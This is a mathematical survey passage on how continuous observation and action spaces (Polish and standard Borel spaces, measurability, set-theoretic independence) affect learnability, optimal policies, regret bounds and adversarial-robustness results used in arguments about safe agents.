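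A quasi-Borel space has no topology, so this approach does not show that a best policy exists. The space of functions from ℝ to ℝ is not standard Borel, so the selection theorems used for planning do not apply to it directly.

### Continuous policies

If the observation space is a compact metric space and actions are real numbers, the continuous policies form a Polish space under the largest-gap distance used earlier for continuous curves. Evaluation is continuous because small changes in the policy and the reading have small effects on the action. Aumann showed that the Borel sets of this space form the smallest σ-algebra containing all events of the form "f(x) lies in B".

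If readings are unbounded, we can instead require policies to converge uniformly on every bounded set of readings. A policy for a whole course of experience is a sequence of functions, one for each length of history. If each reading is a finite list of real numbers, these sequences again form a Polish space.

Continuity is a severe restriction when there are only two actions, since a continuous function from [0,1] to {0,1} must be constant. A thermostat with such a policy could never switch between off and on. One remedy is to let the probability p(x) of choosing action 1 vary continuously. The space of these policies is not compact, because p can rise from 0 to 1 arbitrarily steeply, but it becomes compact if we limit the slope of p to some number L.

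Suppose the correct answer is 1 when x ≥ ½ and 0 otherwise. The discontinuous threshold policy is always correct. If x is uniformly distributed, a continuous policy whose probability of answering 1 rises from 0 to 1 at slope L around ½ is wrong with probability 1/(4L), or 0.0025 for L = 100. But if an opponent chooses x, they can make any continuous policy wrong with probability arbitrarily close to ½ or higher, however steep the policy is. A maximin agent can therefore lose much more from being restricted to continuous policies than an agent that knows the distribution of readings.

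### Ignoring some of a policy's answers

A theorist can ignore differences between policies that do not affect the agent's experience, instead of restricting the policies. Yu does this by replacing each policy with the distribution over histories it produces. This works well for ordinary control problems, but it loses information that a predictor could use. If the agent only ever sees brightness values below ½, its histories contain no information about how it would respond to brighter ones, even though its chance of a prize also depends on those responses.

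Another method treats two policies as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero under one fixed distribution μ. *Random selection of Borel sets* studies this space for two actions, where each policy corresponds to a set. The space is Polish when the distance between two policies is the probability that they choose different actions. When μ is uniform, the space is not compact, because any two of the digit policies dₙ are at distance ½.

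Allowing randomised policies restores compactness under a suitable definition of convergence. Let p(x) be the probability of answering 1 after observing x, and say that pₙ converges to p if the integral of pₙh under μ converges to the integral of ph for every integrable function h. The digit policies then converge to the policy that answers by tossing a fair coin, whatever it observes.

This also gives a maximin policy for a one-step problem with a discontinuous reward. Suppose every distribution in the credal set has a density with respect to μ and the reward is bounded and measurable. The expected reward under each distribution is then continuous in p, so the worst-case reward is upper semicontinuous and attains its maximum. The argument fails if nature can choose any exact reading, because no single μ gives positive probability to every point of [0,1]. The density assumption restricts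 nature in the same kind of way that Yu's absolute continuity assumption restricts an opponent.

### The infra-Bayesian approach

Infra-Bayesian work on hypotheses about whole policies avoids Aumann's theorem by assuming finitely many possible observations at each step. It also uses deterministic policies and treats randomisation as part of the interaction with the world. The agent's action is now a probability distribution over the original actions. A random device selects an original action from it, and the agent sees the result as part of its next observation. This allows for a world that influences the device or a predictor that knows its output.

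Continuous actions are much easier to accommodate here than continuous observations. The agent now has a continuum of actions but still only finitely many observations. Because its policy is deterministic, its past observations determine its past actions. A policy is therefore still a table with countably many entries, each from a compact space of distributions, so the space of policies is compact.

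Appel and Kosoy treat each policy for an episode as a single action, and a model assigns a credal set to each action. If the observations within an episode were continuous, the actions would be functions on a continuum, so Appel and Kosoy would need one of the restrictions above to make the set of actions a measurable space with measurable evaluation.

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses must also respond continuously to the policy, which helps guarantee that an optimal policy exists. When the set of possible observations is finite, this means that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on what happens now. For example, a hypothesis can describe a predictor that fills a box if the agent will make a certain choice in each of the next 100 rounds, but not one that fills it if the agent will make that choice in every future round.

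With continuous observations, the choice of topology would determine which predictors the theory allows. If policies count as the same when they differ only on a set of length zero, a predictor that tests the agent on a uniformly random brightness responds continuously. A predictor that tests it at exactly 0.5 has no well-defined response, because policies that count as the same can differ at any single reading. If policies are instead continuous functions, both predictors respond continuously.

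## Whether continuous observations change what can be learned

An agent that observes only counts can learn to classify them by memorising their labels. Suppose each count comes with a label, 0 or 1, and the pairs are independent draws from an unknown distribution. The agent predicts the label it has seen most often with the current count. Every count with positive probability keeps recurring, so the agent's error rate tends to the lowest any rule can achieve. A continuous reading almost never recurs exactly, so an agent with such readings has to generalise from similar ones.

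Continuous observations can also make learning depend on large cardinals, on the size of the continuum, or on whether certain sets are measurable. These effects disappear if the observation space is standard Borel and the learner and its candidate rules meet mild measurability conditions. Even then, a few problems that are solvable when observations are counts become unsolvable, and learning can be slower. An agent that learns only from the rewards of its own actions can also fail, but because of the number of actions, not the kind of observation.

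### Generalising from similar readings

A learner is *universally consistent* if its error rate tends to the lowest achievable one under every distribution. *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner called OptiNet that is universally consistent on every separable metric space.

1. Choose a distance γ. Select examples that are at least γ apart, until every other example is closer than γ to a selected one.
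2. Assign each example to the nearest selected one, and find the most common label in each group.
3. Give a new observation the label of the group whose selected example is nearest.
4. Repeat this for other values of γ, and keep the value with the best error bound. The bound gets worse with more mistakes on the data and with more selected examples.

For any fixed γ, separability makes the number of selected examples grow more slowly than the number of observations, so the groups become large enough for their majorities to be reliable. If every new observation were at distance 1 from all earlier ones, the learner would have to either memorise every example or put them all in one group.

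OptiNet does not require the space to be compact, complete or finite-dimensional. The more familiar k-nearest-neighbor method, which takes a vote among the k nearest examples, can fail in infinite-dimensional separable spaces.

Hanneke and colleagues also determine exactly which metric spaces have a universally consistent learner. They call a space *essentially separable* if, for every probability distribution on its Borel sets, some separable subset has probability 1. OptiNet is universally consistent on all these spaces, and no measurable learner is universally consistent on any other metric space.

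Whether every metric space is essentially separable depends on large cardinals. An uncountable size κ is *real-valued measurable* if a set of that size has a probability distribution, defined on all its subsets, that gives probability zero to every point and to every union of fewer than κ sets of probability zero. A metric space is essentially separable exactly when each of its discrete subsets has fewer points than the smallest such κ. If no such κ exists, every metric space is essentially separable. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a κ exists, and most set theorists believe that it cannot rule one out either.

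When κ is no larger than the continuum, the main step of the impossibility proof is short. It uses a family of κ classifiers, any two of which disagree with probability at least some fixed ε. An adversary picks the true classifier at random from this family, with each classifier having probability zero. For a given infinite sequence of observations, the learner's output after n steps depends only on the first n labels, which can take finitely many values, so the possible outputs for all n form a countable set. Each output is less than ε/2 away from at most one classifier in the family, so the true classifier is almost surely at least ε/2 away from all of them. For larger κ, Hanneke and colleagues construct two distributions that require different answers but that the learner cannot tell apart.

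This argument cannot work on a Polish space. Under any fixed distribution, the classifiers on a Polish space form a separable space, so a family in which every two members differ by at least ε is countable. A random choice from a countable family must give some member positive probability.

Universal consistency does not bound the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the observation is equally likely to be any of 2n points, and a separate coin toss fixes each point's label. After n examples, the learner has seen at most half the points, so its expected error is at least ¼, although a perfect rule exists. This construction works on any infinite space, including ℕ, so a bound that holds for all distributions requires a restricted class of rules, whether or not the observations are continuous.

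### Sample frequencies that never become reliable

A class of rules is *PAC learnable* (probably approximately correct) if some learner, for every ε, δ > 0, needs only a fixed number of examples to reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution and whichever rule in the class is true. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, the threshold rules "1 if x ≥ c" have VC dimension 1, because none of them labels a smaller number 1 and a larger number 0. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, subject to a measurability condition.

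The usual proof relies on *uniform convergence*, which means that with enough data, all rules in the class simultaneously have an error on the sample close to their true error. Durst and Dudley showed in 1980 that this can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. They assumed the continuum hypothesis, which states that every uncountable set of real numbers has as many members as ℝ.

Under the continuum hypothesis, [0,1] has an ordering in which only countably many numbers come before any given number. The proper initial segments of this ordering are nested, so they form a class of VC dimension 1. Each segment is countable and so has length 0, but any finite sample is contained in one of them. If readings are uniformly distributed, that segment has probability 0 but frequency 1 in the sample, however large the sample is.

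Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth turned this into a failure of learning by adding the whole interval [0,1] to the class. Their learner always fits the data, because it returns the smallest segment containing all the examples labelled 1. If the true set is [0,1], it returns a countable set and has error 1. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) gives a similar example in ZFC alone. It replaces the countable segments with an increasing chain of Borel sets of length 0 whose union does not have length 0. For a suitable distribution, the learner in this example has error 1 on a set of samples with outer probability 1, meaning that every measurable set containing these samples has probability 1.

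Neither example shows that the class is unlearnable, because another learner may succeed, and under the continuum hypothesis one always does. A class of Borel sets has at most as many members as ℝ, so under this hypothesis we can list them with only countably many before each one. The learner returns the first set in the list that fits the data. The learner never goes past the true set in the list, so for any given true set, its possible outputs lie in a countable part of the class. Uniform convergence holds there, with a sample size that depends only on ε, δ and the VC dimension. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, reached the same conclusion from Martin's Axiom, which is weaker than the continuum hypothesis.

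### Conditions that restore the theorem

Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, identify what the proof requires when labels may be noisy. Let er(h) be the true error of a rule h and er_z(h) its error on a sample z of m labelled examples. Define

U(z) = sup |er(h) − er_z(h)| and V(z, z′) = sup |er_z′(h) − er_z(h)|,

where each supremum is over all rules h in the class. Krapp and Wirth call a class *well-behaved* if each rule is measurable and U and V are measurable for all large enough m. If the permitted distributions include all uniform distributions on finite lists of labelled examples, a well-behaved class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The proof shows that the average of U is at most the average of V. V involves only finitely many observations, and a finite VC dimension limits how many ways the rules can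 label them.

In the Durst–Dudley example, V is not measurable, because its average depends on the order of averaging, as with the ordering in Gödel's model. Take two samples, each with two uniformly random readings labelled 0. V is 1 if one sample comes entirely before the other in the ordering, and ½ if the samples are interleaved. The average is 1 if we fix both readings of the first sample and then average over the second, but ½ if we fix the readings alternately from the two samples.

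Most classes used in practice are well-behaved. A class is well-behaved, for example, if every rule in it is a pointwise limit of rules from a countable subclass. The class of all thresholds meets this condition because every threshold is a pointwise limit of thresholds with rational c. Krapp and Wirth also prove learnability for neural networks with common activation functions, provided that every subset of an event of probability zero counts as measurable. *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (2025) points out that a related condition holds when the parameters of the rules form a space that is countable, or separable under a suitable metric.

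*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) gives a weaker condition for problems in which the true rule belongs to the class. Suppose every rule has the form x ↦ e(θ, x), where the observations x form a Polish space, the parameter θ ranges over a standard Borel space and e is a Borel function. The proof uses the probability that some rule does much worse on a second sample than on the first. This event is a projection of a Borel set, so it is analytic and therefore universally measurable, which is enough for the proof even if the event is not Borel. Gupta checked the main results in Lean.

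The condition that the parameters form a standard Borel space is essential. The Durst–Dudley segments are countable sets, so each can be built from intervals in a few steps. Aumann's converse theorem therefore gives a σ-algebra on the segments that makes evaluation measurable. But the segments are not a standard Borel space under any such σ-algebra. If they were, Gupta's theorem would imply uniform convergence, which fails for them.

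Krapp and Wirth leave open whether any class of measurable rules with finite VC dimension is unlearnable when labels may be noisy. That question does not arise in the noiseless case for policies or hypotheses that depend in a Borel way on finitely many real parameters.

### A learning problem that ZFC does not settle

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, found a problem whose solution depends on the size of the continuum. They published the result in 2019 as "Learnability can be undecidable". The learner sees independent draws from an unknown distribution P on [0,1] that puts all its probability on countably many points. It must return a finite set whose probability under P is close to 1.

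The same problem on ℕ is easy. The learner returns all numbers up to the largest one it has seen. After m draws, the chance that the next number is larger than all of them is at most 1/(m + 1).

Under the continuum hypothesis, two observations can replace the largest number. The learner uses the ordering of [0,1] from the Durst–Dudley example and, for each number, a fixed numbered list of that number and the numbers before it in the ordering. Let x be the observation that comes last in the ordering, and y the observation that comes last in the list for x. The learner returns the list for x up to and including y, a finite set containing the whole sample. A new draw can fall outside this set only if it would become x or y when added to the sample. By symmetry, the chance of this after m draws is at most 2/(m + 1), so 199 draws reduce the expected missing probability to at most 1%.

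A similar method works with k + 1 observations on any set of size ℵₖ, where ℵ₀ is the size of ℕ, ℵ₁ is the next larger size, and so on. The problem is solvable exactly when the set is smaller than ℵ_ω, the first size larger than every ℵₖ. ZFC does not determine whether [0,1] is smaller than ℵ_ω, so it does not determine whether the problem is solvable on [0,1]. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, stresses that this differs from undecidability in computer science, such as that of the halting problem.

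The main objection is that these learners are arbitrary functions. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, argues that the problem is not undecidable, because no algorithm solves it. No measurable learner solves it either. Suppose whether a number y is in the learner's output depends measurably on y and the m observations together. Draw N points uniformly from [0,1], and let P give each of them probability 1/N. The output is finite and so has length 0, which means it almost surely contains none of the points the learner has not seen. The output then has probability at most m/N under P, while the set of all N points has probability 1. Since N can be as large as we like, no number of examples is enough.

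Measurability therefore removes the dependence on set theory, but the problem is still solvable on ℕ and unsolvable on [0,1]. This difference matters only if the learner must return exact points. If each returned point also covered all readings within 0.01 of it, 50 points would cover the whole interval.

A second example involves much larger spaces. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, study a learner that sees only members of the unknown set and must return a set from a given class. Let A be an infinite set and b₁, b₂, … a list of points outside A. The class contains every single-point set and every set made up of A and one bⱼ. If the examples are spread over A, the learner has to guess some bⱼ, and a fixed guess fails when non-members are concentrated on that point. A learner can avoid this by guessing at random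 from a long list, or, if it is deterministic, by letting its guess depend on the sample. For example, if A is a set of real numbers, the guess can depend on how many examples fall below a suitable rational number.

This deterministic method works whenever A is no larger than the continuum, so the example causes no difficulty on a standard Borel space. If A has size ℵ_ω, whether a deterministic learner exists is independent of ZFC. No deterministic learner exists if A is larger than every set obtained from ℝ by taking power sets finitely many times.

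Computability is a stronger requirement than measurability, and it changes what can be learned even when observations are counts. *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem* (Kattermann and Krapp, 2026) studies learners that can be implemented as programs. For these learners, finite VC dimension does not characterise PAC learnability, although recent work has found substitutes such as an "effective" VC dimension.

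### How quickly the error falls

Continuous observations can slow learning even in well-behaved classes. Suppose the true rule is "1 if x ≥ c", and the learner uses the smallest observation labelled 1 as its threshold. If observations are counts, let q be the probability of the smallest count that is at least c and can occur. The learner makes no more errors once it has seen this count, so its expected error after n examples is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1 and n = 100, this bound is less than 0.00003. If observations are instead uniform on [0,1] and c = ½, the expected error is about 1/(n + 1), or about 0.01 for n = 100.

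Rounding the readings restores the exponential rate, but this may not help much in practice. If the 16,501 possible readings of the digital thermometer described earlier are equally likely, q is about 0.00006, and the exponential decrease becomes noticeable only after tens of thousands of examples. Until then, the error falls roughly as it does for continuous readings.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, explain such differences with a game. At each turn, an opponent names an observation and the learner names a label for it. The learner wins once no rule in the class fits all the labels so far. For thresholds on ℕ, the learner can win by first naming the label 1, which leaves finitely many values of c, and then choosing labels that eliminate them. On [0,1], the opponent can name the midpoint of the interval of remaining thresholds at every turn,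 so the game never ends.

The learner can use a winning strategy to predict labels by predicting the opposite of the label the strategy gives. Each wrong prediction advances the game by one turn. The game ends after finitely many turns, so the learner makes only finitely many mistakes.

Calculating error probabilities from random data also requires the strategy to be measurable. The Gale–Stewart theorem guarantees that a winning strategy exists, but not that it is measurable. Bousquet and colleagues therefore assume that the observations and the parameters of the rules form Polish spaces, and that the label is a Borel function of both. This is essentially Gupta's condition, since any standard Borel parameter space would also work. Under these assumptions, they prove that a universally measurable winning strategy exists, using the fact that the histories from which the opponent can keep playing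 forever form an analytic set.

Several later papers rely on this method. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) adapts it to many labels, and *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) uses such strategies when no rule in the class fits perfectly. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (2026) applies it to a game in which the learner chooses between two proposed labels. The underlying theorem allows the opponent's moves to form any Polish space, but it requires the learner to have only countably many responses at each turn.

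### Learning from the rewards of one's own actions

In a *contextual bandit* problem, the agent observes a context, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on both, but never learns what the other actions would have earned. In *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning*, Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023) ask when an agent's average reward can catch up with that of the best policy, whatever fixed relation holds between contexts, actions and rewards. The contexts need not be independent draws. The answer depends on the number of actions.

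| Actions | Condition on the contexts for learning to be possible |
|---|---|
| Finitely many | For every division of the contexts into countably many measurable cells, the number of cells visited by time T grows more slowly than T |
| Countably infinitely many | For every sequence of measurable sets that shrinks to the empty set, the long-run frequency of visits to these sets tends to 0 |
| Uncountably many | No sequence of contexts is enough |

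With finitely many actions, an agent can learn on exactly the same sequences of contexts as it could if it saw the correct answer after every step. Independent draws from one distribution meet the conditions in the first two rows. In each of these cases, a single learner succeeds on every sequence of contexts that meets the condition.

The second condition is stricter than the first. Suppose the context is the number k from step 2ᵏ until just before step 2ᵏ⁺¹, so that the agent has seen only ten contexts by step 1,000. If there are two actions, the agent can try both in each new context and then keep using the better one. Now suppose there are infinitely many actions, but only one earns a reward of 1 in context k, and it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 8ᵏ. The agent has 2ᵏ attempts, so its chance of finding that action is at most 1 in 4ᵏ. These chances have a finite sum, so the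 agent almost surely succeeds in only finitely many contexts, and its average reward tends to 0. A policy that always took the rewarded action would earn 1 at every step. Continuity does not cause this failure, since the contexts and actions are all natural numbers.

With uncountably many actions, learning can be impossible even in a single context. If one secret action, drawn uniformly at random from [0,1], earns 1 and all others earn 0, an agent that tries one action per step almost surely never finds it.

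This difficulty disappears if the reward is a continuous function of the action and the set of actions is separable, because some action in a countable dense set then comes within any chosen error of the best. The agent can ignore all other actions, which reduces the problem to the case in the second row of the table. If the set of actions is also compact and the rate at which the reward changes with the action has the same bound in every context, a finite grid of actions is enough for any chosen error, as in the first row.

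The contexts can be continuous in all these cases. A robot that chooses among finitely many motor commands falls under the first row, however finely its camera measures brightness.

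## Whether continuous observations change conclusions about safe agents

When observations become continuous, the conclusion of a theorem about a finite model may fail, hold with worse constants or a slower rate, or stay the same but need a different proof. The table shows which of these happens to four conclusions that an argument for an agent's safety might use. In the first two rows, the agent is assumed to have finitely many actions.

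| Conclusion | Compact spaces | Polish spaces | Standard Borel spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does about as well as a true but incomplete hypothesis guarantees | Only the proof changes | Only the proof changes | Only the proof changes |
| Regret against the best policy grows more slowly than time | Slower rate, given continuity | Slower rate, if distant states also matter little | No general rate |
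| An optimal policy exists | Yes, under continuity conditions | Often only a nearly optimal one | Often only a nearly optimal one |
| An optimal classifier for perturbed inputs exists | Yes | Yes, if bounded sets have compact closure | Undefined until someone specifies the possible perturbations |

### Guarantees from incomplete hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be true without describing the environment completely. Appel and Kosoy prove that, for problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, regret over T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

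A finite hypothesis of this kind can be true of a continuous environment. Suppose a robot has finitely many commands and its next position depends only on its current position and command. We can divide the positions into m measurable cells and score each cell by its lowest reward. For each cell and command, the hypothesis allows every distribution over next cells that some position in the cell could produce, along with all their mixtures and limits. If the robot sees only its current cell, its exact position has some distribution within that cell, so the actual distribution of the next cell is always a mixture that the hypothesis allows. The finite bound therefore applies. This argument needs no topology, so it works on any standard Borel space.

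The resulting guarantee may be weak, because the maximin value assumes that nature picks the worst position within the cell at every step. Suppose positions lie in [0,1] and this pessimism costs the robot at most c/m per episode, compared with the best policy that sees exact positions. The total shortfall is then at most about

cT/m + C√(m³T),

where C depends on H and A. Choosing m close to T^(1/5) makes both terms of order T^(4/5). This is still sublinear, but it grows faster than the √T for a fixed finite problem. To cut the average shortfall tenfold, the finite problem needs 100 times as many episodes and the continuous one needs 100,000 times as many. For positions in a three-dimensional cube, the same calculation gives T^(10/11), and a tenfold improvement takes 10¹¹ times as many episodes. These are upper bounds for one simple method, and a better method may learn faster. If the reward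 or the robot's movement is discontinuous, a finer grid may not reduce the cost of the pessimism at all.

The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of space. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the maximin value because, in some finite robust problems, an agent's regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

### Inputs that an attacker can reach

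The best-documented effect of continuous inputs on a safety property concerns *adversarial robustness*, a classifier's resistance to small, deliberate changes in its input. Changes to an image that people can't see can make a neural network mislabel it. Suppose an attacker can move an input by a distance of at most r, and a classifier gives the label 1 to inputs in a region A and 0 to all others. Let A_r be the set of inputs within distance r of some point in A. The attacker can make the classifier mislabel an input whose true label is 0 exactly when the input lies in A_r. The *adversarial risk* is the probability that the attacker can cause a mistake:

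P(x ∈ A_r and the label is 0) + P(x ∈ (Aᶜ)_r and the label is 1),

where Aᶜ is the complement of A.

Pydi and Jog (2022) show in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the probability of A_r is the highest probability that A can have after an attacker moves every input by at most r. The distributions that the attacker can produce form a credal set, so minimising adversarial risk under this definition is a maximin problem. On ℝᵈ this credal set is compact, so it satisfies the compact almost-support condition from the Polish-space theory.

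With a finite or countable set of inputs, every set A_r has a probability. Pydi and Jog point out that on a continuum, A_r may not be a Borel set even if A is. For example, an image with three pixels is a point in three-dimensional space, where we can use ordinary straight-line distance. Take a vertical line and the surface of a tube of radius r around it, and let A be a Borel subset of this surface. A point on the line is at distance exactly r from the points of the surface at the same height, and farther from all its other points, so it belongs to A_r exactly when A contains a point at that height. The part of A_r on the line is therefore the projection of A onto the line, and projections of Borel sets need not be Borel.

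The whole construction fits inside a cube, so compactness doesn't prevent the problem. The problem can't arise with a single real-valued reading, because A_r is then a union of intervals of length 2r, which is an open set plus at most countably many endpoints.

Even when A_r is not Borel, it is analytic and therefore universally measurable, so Pydi and Jog can define the adversarial risk of every Borel classifier. They report that some theoretical work contains "incorrect proofs and insufficient assumptions" because it neglected measurability.

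Another solution is to let the attacker move inputs only by strictly less than r. A_r is then a union of open balls, so it is open. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) uses this definition partly for that reason. However, the two definitions can give different answers. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, give the example of two differently labeled inputs exactly 2r apart, each with probability ½. An attacker who can move inputs by exactly r can bring both to the midpoint, so every classifier has a risk of at least ½. If the attacker can only move them by less than r, some classifier has a risk of 0.

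García Trillos and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable risks under the two definitions agree for all but countably many values of r. If the inputs in each class have a probability density on ℝᵈ, Pydi and Jog's results imply that the two definitions agree for every classifier and every r, because the points at distance exactly r from a region have zero volume.

More general attacks need their own measurability condition. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) considers inputs uniformly distributed on [0,2] and a classifier that gives the label 1 to inputs below 1. The attacker can change x only if it lies in a non-measurable subset M of (0,1), and can then only move it to x + 1. The vulnerable inputs are exactly those in M, so their probability is undefined. Requiring the set of possible pairs of original and perturbed inputs to be Borel excludes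 this example, because the set of vulnerable inputs is then analytic.

### Optimal robust classifiers

Without an attacker, an optimal classifier gives each input its more likely label. When there is an attacker, the label of one input affects the risk at every input within distance r, so one can't choose the labels separately.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, set out to prove that an optimal classifier exists on ℝᵈ if at least one of the two classes has a density. They take a sequence of regions whose risks approach the lowest possible value, choose a subsequence whose perturbed regions converge except on a set of volume zero, and show that a suitable limit region attains that value. The extended version corrects two errors in the theorem statements of the original 2021 paper, one of which concerned the measurability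 of perturbed sets in arbitrary metric spaces.

The corrected version still relies on a claim that ZFC cannot prove. Awasthi and colleagues search among universally measurable regions, and state that A_r is universally measurable whenever A is. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) makes the same claim for functions. The tube gives a counterexample in some models of set theory. As the section on worst-case planning explained, ZFC can't rule out a coanalytic set in the square whose projection is not universally measurable. If such a set exists, wrapping it around the tube gives a set A that is universally measurable, but the part of A_r on the central line is not. The same difficulty arises when an agent plans against an opponent, because both problems apply a second projection after taking a complement.

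The existence of an optimal classifier does not depend on that claim. García Trillos and colleagues prove that an optimal Borel classifier exists for any finite number of labels, without assuming densities. The classifier may have to choose labels at random, but with two labels a deterministic one is enough. Their proof replaces the attacker's fixed limit with a sequence of continuous penalties for moving an input, solves the problem for each penalty, and takes a limit that is still Borel. They assume that bounded sets of inputs have compact closure, which holds in ℝᵈ but fails in infinite-dimensional spaces of curves. For more general measures of error, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) constructs a Borel classifier with the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski selection theorem, which planners also use to choose actions.

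Optimal regions can also have a simple shape. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that adversarial risk does not increase if we remove every point within distance r of a region's complement and then expand what is left by r. The new region is a union of balls of radius r, so it has no thin pieces like the subsets of the tube.

*Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) studies the attacker's side of the problem. It treats adversarial risk as ordinary risk plus a penalty for how much the classifier's output can change within distance r. The paper uses Prokhorov's theorem to show that some random perturbation of each input attains this penalty when closed bounded sets of inputs are compact and the classifier's output is continuous and tends to zero far away. For classifiers that are only bounded and measurable, the corresponding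 maximum usually does not exist. The conditions for an optimum then involve finitely additive measures, which include the generalised limits that invalidated the 2020 duality proof for inframeasures.

Even when an optimal classifier exists for every data distribution, its risk can change abruptly between similar distributions. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three classes in which the lowest achievable risk is ⅓ for every distribution in a sequence but ⅔ for the limit. So a very accurate estimate of the data distribution can give a badly wrong estimate of the lowest achievable risk. This discontinuity matters more for a safety argument than whether the optimal classifier is Borel, because an engineer never knows the data distribution exactly.

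### Learning to resist attacks

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) shows that, in the worst case over data distributions, learning to resist attacks requires no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. If some rule in a class of VC dimension d resists every attack, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to reduce the adversarial risk to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Earlier bounds could be exponential in d. The basic learner trains a rule on each subset of the examples and labels a new input by majority vote of these rules.

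This bound holds for every rule about which perturbations are possible and doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Hanneke and Shaeiri separately assume that the worst-case values in their proof are measurable, and note that this does not follow from a finite VC dimension. The assumption holds automatically when the set of inputs is countable.

The main proofs in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) cover only countable sets of inputs. An appendix extends them to standard Borel spaces by making the learner's choices measurable, which requires some further assumptions about the class of rules. The same learning guarantees then hold.

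Computability can change the conclusion even when inputs are natural numbers. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) constructs a class of rules that a program can learn when there is no attacker. With an attacker, the class is still learnable if the learner need not be computable, but no program that must return a rule from the class can learn it.

### An action close to a forbidden region

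For example, suppose an agent chooses a position x ≥ 0 and receives a reward of x, but positions with x ≥ 1 are forbidden. As in the earlier examples with a dial, no optimal action exists, because the agent can always gain by moving closer to 1. The ε-optimal actions are those from 1 − ε up to but not including 1, so a smaller ε forces the agent closer to the boundary.

Now suppose the agent's final position differs from its target by a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.01. If it aims at 0.999, it crosses the boundary about 46% of the time. An agent restricted to a grid with spacing 0.1 would choose 0.9, which is ten standard deviations from the boundary, and would almost never cross it.

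The coarse grid prevents crossings only by accident. A grid with spacing 0.33 is even coarser, but it includes 0.99, and an agent aiming there crosses about 16% of the time. A grid with spacing 0.001 includes 0.999 and brings back the 46% risk. Making the set of allowed actions compact doesn't help either. If the rule forbids only positions above 1 and the agent can't aim beyond 1, an optimal action now exists, which is to aim at exactly 1, but the agent then crosses half the time, more often than with the nearly optimal actions before.

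The fault is mainly in the objective, which ignores the error in the agent's movement. Suppose instead that the agent aims at a point a in [0,1] and loses 10 if it crosses. Its expected reward is

a − 10 · P(a + 0.01Z ≥ 1),

where Z has a standard normal distribution. This is a continuous function on a compact interval, so it has a maximum, at about a = 0.965. An agent that aims there crosses about once in 3,700 attempts. A grid with spacing 0.001 gives almost the same answer. With this objective, the continuous model and a fine grid agree, and the safety margin follows from the size of the error and the cost of crossing.

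The continuous model still has one advantage. A theorist who tries and fails to prove that an optimal action exists has a reason to examine what happens near the boundary. The finite model gives 0.9 as the optimal action, with no indication that this answer depends on the grid.

### Two views of the general theory

One view is that theorists need general spaces for proofs, but that these spaces have little effect on what a designer should do. Much of the evidence above supports this view. A finite hypothesis can be true of a continuous environment, optimal robust classifiers on ℝᵈ can be Borel, and the number of examples needed to resist attacks does not depend on the size of the input space. Real sensors also report finitely many values. A theorist who holds this view can reasonably work with finite models and leave extensions to general spaces to specialists.

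The other view is that working in general spaces reveals assumptions that go unnoticed in a finite model. In a finite model, every minimum exists, every set is measurable, and different rewards are separated by a positive gap. A theorist with a continuous model has to specify how quickly rewards change, whether an attacker can move an input by exactly r, and how imprecise the agent's movements are. Mistakes in published work on adversarial risk show that specialists can overlook such assumptions.

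Each view is right about different assumptions. The measurability problems affect proofs but rarely change a practical recommendation. The slow learning rate, the jumps in adversarial risk and the missing safety margin all matter to a designer, and all depend on distances. The second view therefore gives a good reason to use a metric and to state how fast rewards and probabilities change, which a theorist can do on a compact space. It gives much less reason to prefer standard Borel spaces, where small perturbations are undefined without a metric.

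As of December 2026, neither Kosoy nor Appel appears to have published a view on whether any conclusion about alignment depends on using Polish spaces, and critics of infra-Bayesianism don't appear to have addressed the question either. Appel's published reasons for using these spaces, described earlier, are mathematical. Appel and Kosoy do discuss the safety of physical agents when they motivate their robust hypotheses. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose sensors cover only its surroundings, so unknown objects can enter that area with probabilities that vary by day and place. This problem would remain even if every sensor reported one of finitely many values.
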